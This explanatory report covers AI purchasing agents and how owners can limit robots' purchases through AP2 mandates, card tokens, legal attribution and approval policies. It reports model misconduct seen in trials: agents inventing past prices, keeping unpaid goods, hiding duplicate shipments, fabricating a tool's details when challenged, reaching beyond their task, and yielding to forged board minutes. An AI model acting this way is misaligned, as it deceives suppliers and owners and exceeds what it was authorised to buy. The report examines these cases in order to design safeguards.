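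Some agents have also become dishonest buyers. In the September tests, Opus 5.5 made up past prices to use in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. If a model gets cheap filters this way, the robot's owner could lose a supplier or face a lawsuit. Because the benchmark counts only the final balance, these tricks can raise an agent's score.

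### Which mistakes are becoming rarer?

The purchasing errors in these trials fall into six groups. The table gives an example of each and compares the older models with the newer ones.

| Error | Example | Change with newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | Luna's endless candles | Better at finding a requested product, still poor at deciding what to stock |
| Wrong quantity | 1,000 toilet-seat covers | No clear improvement: Fable 5.2 ordered too little |
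| Poor price | GPT-5.1's $6 energy drinks | Much better among the leading models, but uneven |
| Persuasion by others | The forged board minutes | Not shown to be solved |
| Invented facts | A payment account that did not exist | Confused inventions seem rarer, but deliberate lies have appeared |
| Purchases outside the task | An attempt to license algorithms from MIT | No reliable count |

The evidence is strongest for prices. The top models on Vending-Bench 2 did well partly because they bought at low prices, and Claudius sold less at a loss once its records included what it had paid. Better records probably account for part of Claudius's improvement, which is encouraging because a robot's owner can supply them without waiting for a better model.

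Models' resistance to persuasion has not improved as clearly as their bargaining, and a model that bargains better can still accept a forged document. In the newsroom, Sonnet 4.5 held out longer than Sonnet 3.7 but also ended up giving everything away. Opus 4.8, released in 2026, had trouble with adversarial agents, according to a post copied by Backlist.

Invented facts are harder to assess because a false statement can be a mistake or a lie. In 2025, an agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon basket and left the final click to a person. When an Andon Labs founder challenged it, the agent made up a name and a list of settings for the tool. Andon Labs found that almost all the deception it saw that year served to please a customer. The false price histories of 2026 instead served to get a better deal. An invented tool may be the bigger worry for a robot's owner,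 because people will be left waiting for a part if the robot wrongly reports having ordered it.

The attempt to license algorithms began when a customer claimed to have a million dollars to spend. The agent wrote to MIT on behalf of a vending machine business, but a human reviewer stopped the email. This is one of the few cases where an approval step clearly worked, probably because the request looked absurd to anyone outside the conversation. A reviewer would find it much harder to notice that an order was for the wrong version of a wheel motor.

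### Is restocking from a short list easier?

A robot that replenishes a few approved supplies has a far easier job than Claudius. It can't buy a live fish if its list contains only three filters, and it has no discounts to give away. If the filters cost $10, $12 and $15, buying 40 of the most expensive instead of the cheapest wastes $200. The trials therefore seem to offer little evidence about how often such a robot would buy the wrong item or something outside its task.

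The list is less effective at preventing errors in quantity. An extra zero turns an order for 40 of the $12 filters into an order for 400, which raises the bill from $480 to $4,800. The robot could also order twice if it loses track of the first delivery. Spending limits can reduce the losses from both errors, but they can't correct an inaccurate stock count.

A list also doesn't protect against persuasion if the agent can change it. Claudius had refused simple requests for lower prices, but the forged minutes worked because they changed the rules themselves. An attacker could target a robot in a similar way by sending a fake notice that a filter has been discontinued, with a link to its replacement.

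Buying from a short list may not require a language model, since simple threshold software can already reorder a fixed filter and isn't open to persuasion. A language model becomes useful when a supplier closes, a delivery goes missing or the approved product no longer exists. In situations like these, however, GPT-5.1 paid a company that had gone out of business and Fable 5.2 assumed that someone was testing it. Such problems might arise once or twice a year with filters, but could arise almost every time a robot buys a replacement motor.

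## What permissions should limit a robot's purchases?

A robot's owner can set a mandate in advance, which is a recorded authorisation that states what the robot may buy and under what conditions. Other companies can then check each order against the mandate. This can't prevent every bad purchase, but a robot that believes a forged notice can waste only as much money as its mandate allows.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for mandates, in September 2025. The following April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets standards for secure logins, announced that it would develop standards for agents' purchases, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent.

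### One order of filters, from instruction to delivery

Suppose the owner of some cleaning robots wants them to order 40 filters whenever the stock falls to 17. The robots may choose any of three approved filters, buy from either of two shops and spend up to $600. AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, sets out how a single order would work if the owner is away when the stock runs low.

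The robots' buying software, or shopping agent, first turns the owner's instruction into two draft mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable filters, the quantity and the two shops. The payment mandate sets the maximum amount, the shops the agent may pay and the card it may use. Both mandates are still "open" because nobody knows yet which filter the agent will choose or what it will cost.

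The owner reads the drafts in an app, such as a digital wallet, that runs on ordinary code rather than a language model. After checking the owner's fingerprint, the app signs both mandates with the owner's cryptographic key. Each signature shows who approved the mandate and exposes any later change, so the agent can't change $600 to $6,000 undetected. Each mandate also names the agent's key, so a thief who copied the mandate couldn't use it without that key.

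When the stock falls to 17, the agent puts 40 of the $12 filters in a basket. The shop signs the basket and its $480 price. The agent fills in "closed" versions of the two mandates for this exact order and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the basket, a short code that would change if the basket's contents changed. This prevents anyone from using the payment for a different basket.

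Three parties then check the order:

| Who checks | What they can check | What they can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The wallet that holds the owner's card details | The amount, the shop, the card and the date | Whether the filters fit |
| The shop | That the basket is the one it signed, and that the items, quantity and shop are within the owner's limits | Whether the robots need more filters |
| The shop's payment processor | That the payment belongs to this order | Whether the owner read the mandate before signing it |

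The wallet checks the payment mandate first and, if it passes, issues a payment token for the agent to give to the shop. The agent shows each party only the parts of a mandate that the party needs. It sends the payment mandate, which contains the $600 limit, to the wallet but not to the shop. This makes it harder for the shop to raise its price to the limit, unless the shop also processes its own payments.

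If the agent tried to buy 400 filters, the shop would have to reject the order, because the quantity in the basket has to match the mandate exactly. The shop would accept the extra zero only if it was already in the draft and the owner signed it without noticing. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that a shop that is unsure about an order can also ask the owner to come back and confirm it. This would be useful if the manufacturer had replaced one of the filters with a new version.

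After the payment goes through, the agent receives a signed receipt from the payment processor and another from the shop, which can include an order number. The receipts don't show that the filters have arrived, so the robot still has to count them and compare the part number on the box with the one in the basket. If the shop sent the wrong filters, the mandates and receipts would show what each side had agreed to, but settling the dispute would fall outside AP2.

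### Why repeat orders are harder

At three filters a day, the fleet needs about 27 orders of 40 filters a year. The owner could sign a new pair of mandates for each order, but would probably prefer to sign once. AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows this by limiting how often the agent may pay, such as monthly, and setting a total budget. But the specification forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, which seems to conflict with monthly reuse. The check on items also doesn't support using one mandate for several baskets. AP2 therefore suits a single conditional purchase better than a year of repeat filter orders.

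It is also hard to decide how long a mandate should last. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, and the sample mandates in its documentation expire after an hour. But a fleet that has just restocked may not need filters for almost two weeks, so its mandate may have to last much longer. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* accepts that some mandates will last a long time and advises developers to let owners manage them and to notify owners of what the agent does.

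The owner's app also has to send the spending limit in the right unit. AP2 defines the maximum for an order in cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. An app that sent 600 for a $600 limit would authorise only $6.

A budget also requires somebody to keep a running total. If the fleet pays through two wallets and each counts only its own payments, the agent could spend the same budget twice. Shops, card issuers and card networks don't routinely share what a customer has authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has proposed a shared record they could all consult before, during and after a purchase. Its draft focuses on recurring purchases and cumulative budgets, and was open for comment until 30 September 2026.

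Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for online shopping that works with AP2, mandates apply only when both the seller and the agent's platform have declared support for them. A small supplier of wheel motors that takes orders by email couldn't check a mandate.

### Other payment schemes

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have a rival standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, an unofficial comparison, describes it as connecting an AI assistant directly to a shop's checkout, with payment through a Stripe token. AP2 focuses on proving what the buyer authorised and isn't tied to one payment company. The comparison also describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as a way for a shop to check that an agent is genuine. That would help a shop turn away impostors, but it wouldn't stop a genuine agent from ordering the wrong filter.

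Card companies can also build limits into the payment details. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, the agent gets a token instead of the card number, and the customer can restrict the token by amount, frequency, approval procedure or trusted sellers. A Mastercard product director describes this in Lupa.cz's *Agentní nakupování přichází*, part of a series that Mastercard partnered on. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 standardises how people define and communicate their consent, while Mastercard's Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify it.

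American Express published its own framework, Intent Intelligence, on 13 October. The customer approves instructions, such as the seller and maximum budget, which set the scope of the payment details the agent receives. The main difference from current practice, according to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, is that before the agent buys anything, the card issuer learns what the customer authorised. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) notes that the framework had no live integrations when it was published.

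### The hand cream that came back into stock

In a small trial in Poland, a customer of the online shop Your KAYA set up a conditional purchase with an AI agent. The customer wanted a coconut and almond hand cream that had sold out, and told the agent through the shop's chat assistant to buy it when it was back in stock. The customer authorised the payment in advance by entering a six-digit code from BLIK, a Polish mobile payment system, and approving it in a banking app.

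The agent kept checking the shop until the cream was back in stock, then put it in the basket and paid 19.99 złoty without needing the customer to do anything. The purchase took place on 9 September 2026 in a single pilot, according to e-biznes.pl's *BLIK*.

BLIK claims that the pilot confirms the technology is ready at every stage. One successful purchase shows that the stages can work together, but not how often they would fail. The purchase was also about as easy as possible, with one product from one shop, where the Polish start-up Juo had set up the agent's chat. The agent didn't have to decide whether a similar cream would do, and BLIK doesn't describe testing what would happen if the price doubled. A robot waiting for an approved filter to return to stock would have much the same job, but one replacing a discontinued motor would have to judge which substitute was suitable.

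BLIK also works with the opposite arrangement. The Paypers' *paymove brings BLIK payments to AI assistants in Poland* describes a service in which the agent fills the basket and starts the payment, but the customer has to confirm every transaction in a banking app that shows the amount and the seller. Paymove, the company behind the service, says it is available in more than 2,000 locations.

### An example policy

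A mandate covers the order itself, so the owner also needs rules about when the robot may place an order and what it should do afterwards. The table gives example rules for the cleaning robots.

| Rule | Setting | Error it prevents | Delay it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved items | Three filters, listed by part number | Buying an unrelated product | None for listed items |
| Approved sellers | Two shops the owner has used before | Paying a fake shop | None unless both have sold out |
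| Limit per order | 40 filters and $600 | An extra zero, or a very high price | None within the limit |
| Limit per month | $1,500 | Small mistakes that add up | None until the money runs out |
| One open order per item | No new filter order until the last one arrives or someone cancels it | Duplicate orders | A few days if a parcel goes missing |
| Compatibility check | The part number must match the robot's own parts record | A motor with the wrong connector | Seconds, or up to a day if a person has to look |
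| Human approval | Anything new, and any chemical, battery or blade | An unsuitable or dangerous purchase | Minutes to a day or more |
| Log | Stock count, reason, price and receipt for each order | A false report that the robot has ordered something | Almost none |
| Cancellation and return | 24 hours to cancel, and no opening the box until the label has passed a check | Being stuck with an unwanted item | None if the order proceeds meanwhile, a day if it waits |

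The limits work best together. Suppose the software ignores filters already on order and places a $480 order for 40 filters every day until the first delivery arrives four days later. Without limits, it would place four orders and spend $1,920. The monthly limit alone would block the fourth order but still leave the owner with 120 filters. The rule about open orders would block the second order. The monthly limit leaves room for normal use, since the fleet will need at most three orders in a month, or $1,440.

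The owner can make up for the delay from human approval by ordering filters earlier. If approval can take a day, the wait for a delivery can grow from four days to five, so the reorder point rises from 17 to 20 and the owner keeps three more filters on the shelf. Ordering earlier won't help with a motor that fails without warning, so each day of waiting for approval leaves the robot idle for another day unless the owner keeps a spare motor.

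A log is most useful when it draws on other people's records as well as the agent's own reports. In the earlier trials, one agent invented a purchasing tool. A robot's software could report an order as placed only after receiving a signed receipt with an order number from the shop.

Text in a scene or product listing can mislead a buying agent, so ordinary code should enforce these rules and only the owner should be able to change them. AP2 likewise requires ordinary code to check a mandate, even if a language model handles the rest of the purchase.

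A laboratory could keep the same rules and change the settings. Its robot might reorder an approved pipette tip freely but ask before switching to another maker's, because a tip that fits badly could spoil an experiment. The limit per order would have to allow for days when the robot needs 2,000 tips. The person responsible for chemical safety would need to approve any new solvent, even a cheap one, because the danger has little to do with the price. Even with permission to buy a chemical, the robot would still have to follow the physical safety rules for storing and using it.

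### Who is bound by the order?

If a robot orders the wrong filters, its owner will usually be bound by the order. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* for countries to adopt, and the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on it in December 2024. Article 7 lets the buyer and seller agree on a procedure for deciding to whom an automated order is attributed. If they haven't agreed on one, the order is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result is not enough by itself to deny this attribution, though a separate article deals with unexpected actions.

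The model law applies only in countries that have adopted it. In the United States, most states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Ohio's version, which the legal research site Trellis reproduces, allows the software agents of two parties to form a contract even if nobody knew about or reviewed what the agents did. An owner therefore can't get out of an order just because no human saw it.

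These rules help settle whether the owner has a contract with the shop, but not who ultimately pays for a mistake. UNCITRAL leaves other law to determine the legal consequences of attributing an action. If a software fault caused the robot to order the wrong part, the owner might have a claim against the robot's manufacturer, depending on their contract and national law. The claim could be difficult to prove because, according to an UNCITRAL working paper, it may be hard to explain what an autonomous AI system did or to trace its output to the will of a particular party. A signed mandate and a log would help with both.

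A laboratory can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing with its supplier in advance that an order counts only if it comes with a valid mandate, because the model law gives priority to a procedure that the parties have agreed on. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms for businesses in this position. The European Law Institute has not approved it.

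In the EU, people who buy goods online for private use can also generally withdraw from the contract within 14 days without giving a reason. A household could then return filters that its robot didn't need. A company that runs cleaning robots or a laboratory generally doesn't have this right and would depend on the seller's returns policy.

The law is less clear when the robot goes beyond what its owner approved. Article 46 of Poland's payment services law requires banks to refund payments that a customer didn't authorise. Warszawa w Pigułce's *Agenci AI testują samodzielne zakupy i płatności w Polsce* reports that the industry still has to settle when this refund protects a customer whose agent made a mistake and when only the 14-day right of withdrawal applies. If a robot orders approved filters that nobody needs, the owner did authorise the payment, so withdrawal looks like the right remedy.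 If it buys a games console with a mandate for filters, the owner has a good argument for a refund. The hardest case is a robot that has a mandate to buy "a suitable filter" and buys one that doesn't fit.

Card companies may offer more protection than the law requires. American Express plans to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error if the agent is registered and has sent the company the customer's authenticated instructions. The customer must first try to return the item where possible. According to ABC Money, customers may be unable to claim if their instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. An owner who wants this protection should therefore specify the part number, quantity and maximum price.

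### Approving every purchase or setting a budget

Many people would rather approve each purchase. In a Polish survey cited in e-biznes.pl's *Visa testuje zakupy z agentami AI z bankami i operatorami płatności*, 71% of respondents did not want AI to buy something for them on its own. Rzeczpospolita's *AI zrobi zakupy za Polaków?* reports that in Visa's research, 62% feared that an agent would buy something without their consent. These surveys measure worries about agents in general, and people might answer differently about a robot that can only buy three kinds of filter.

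If a person approves every purchase, they can notice problems that no rule anticipated. One reviewer, for example, stopped an agent from trying to license algorithms from MIT. Approval also leaves little doubt about whether the customer authorised the payment, because the customer saw the exact item and price.

Companies in the same trial can describe the customer's role differently. Rzeczpospolita reported that the buyer had to authorise every transaction in Visa's Polish pilot of November 2026. The payment company PayU describes its part of the pilot as letting the agent pay without the customer's direct involvement at that stage, in a text Eska published as *PayU, we współpracy z Visa, uruchomił w Polsce pilotaż zakupów*. The customer may have confirmed the purchase earlier, but the difference matters to anyone who has to decide whether a payment was authorised.

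The main argument for a budget is that people soon stop reading approval requests that are nearly always fine. Somebody who has approved 27 identical filter orders may well approve the 28th without noticing that it is for 400 filters. A budget limits spending even when nobody is paying attention. It also lets the robot order at night or while the owner is on holiday, when an approval request might go unanswered until the filters run out.

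A budget can stop the agent from spending the rest of the owner's money. With India's UPI Reserve Pay, the customer sets aside a sum for one seller, and each purchase comes out of that sum. *Agentic commerce* (Kawale, 2025) describes a pilot in which people used Reserve Pay to buy groceries from the online shop BigBasket through ChatGPT. BigBasket focused on inexpensive items while it learned how people used the system. A robot with $600 reserved at a filter shop could waste all of it on filters but couldn't spend any of it elsewhere.

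Whether human approval is worthwhile depends on how often the robot is wrong and what a mistake costs. Suppose one filter order in 100 is wrong, each wrong order costs $50 in postage and time, and a person catches half of the mistakes. Each check saves an average of 25 cents, so if a check takes two minutes, an hour of checking saves $7.50. If instead one motor order in five is wrong and each wrong motor costs $200, mostly because the robot stands idle, a person who catches half of the mistakes saves an average of $20 per check.

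On these figures, the owner should give the robot a budget for filters and approve each motor purchase. The writer at e-biznes.pl similarly suggests first letting agents repeat familiar orders with a fixed product, supplier and acceptable price. A request to approve a motor should include the diagnosis and part number as well as the price, because a person who sees only "wheel motor, $300" can't tell whether it is the right one.
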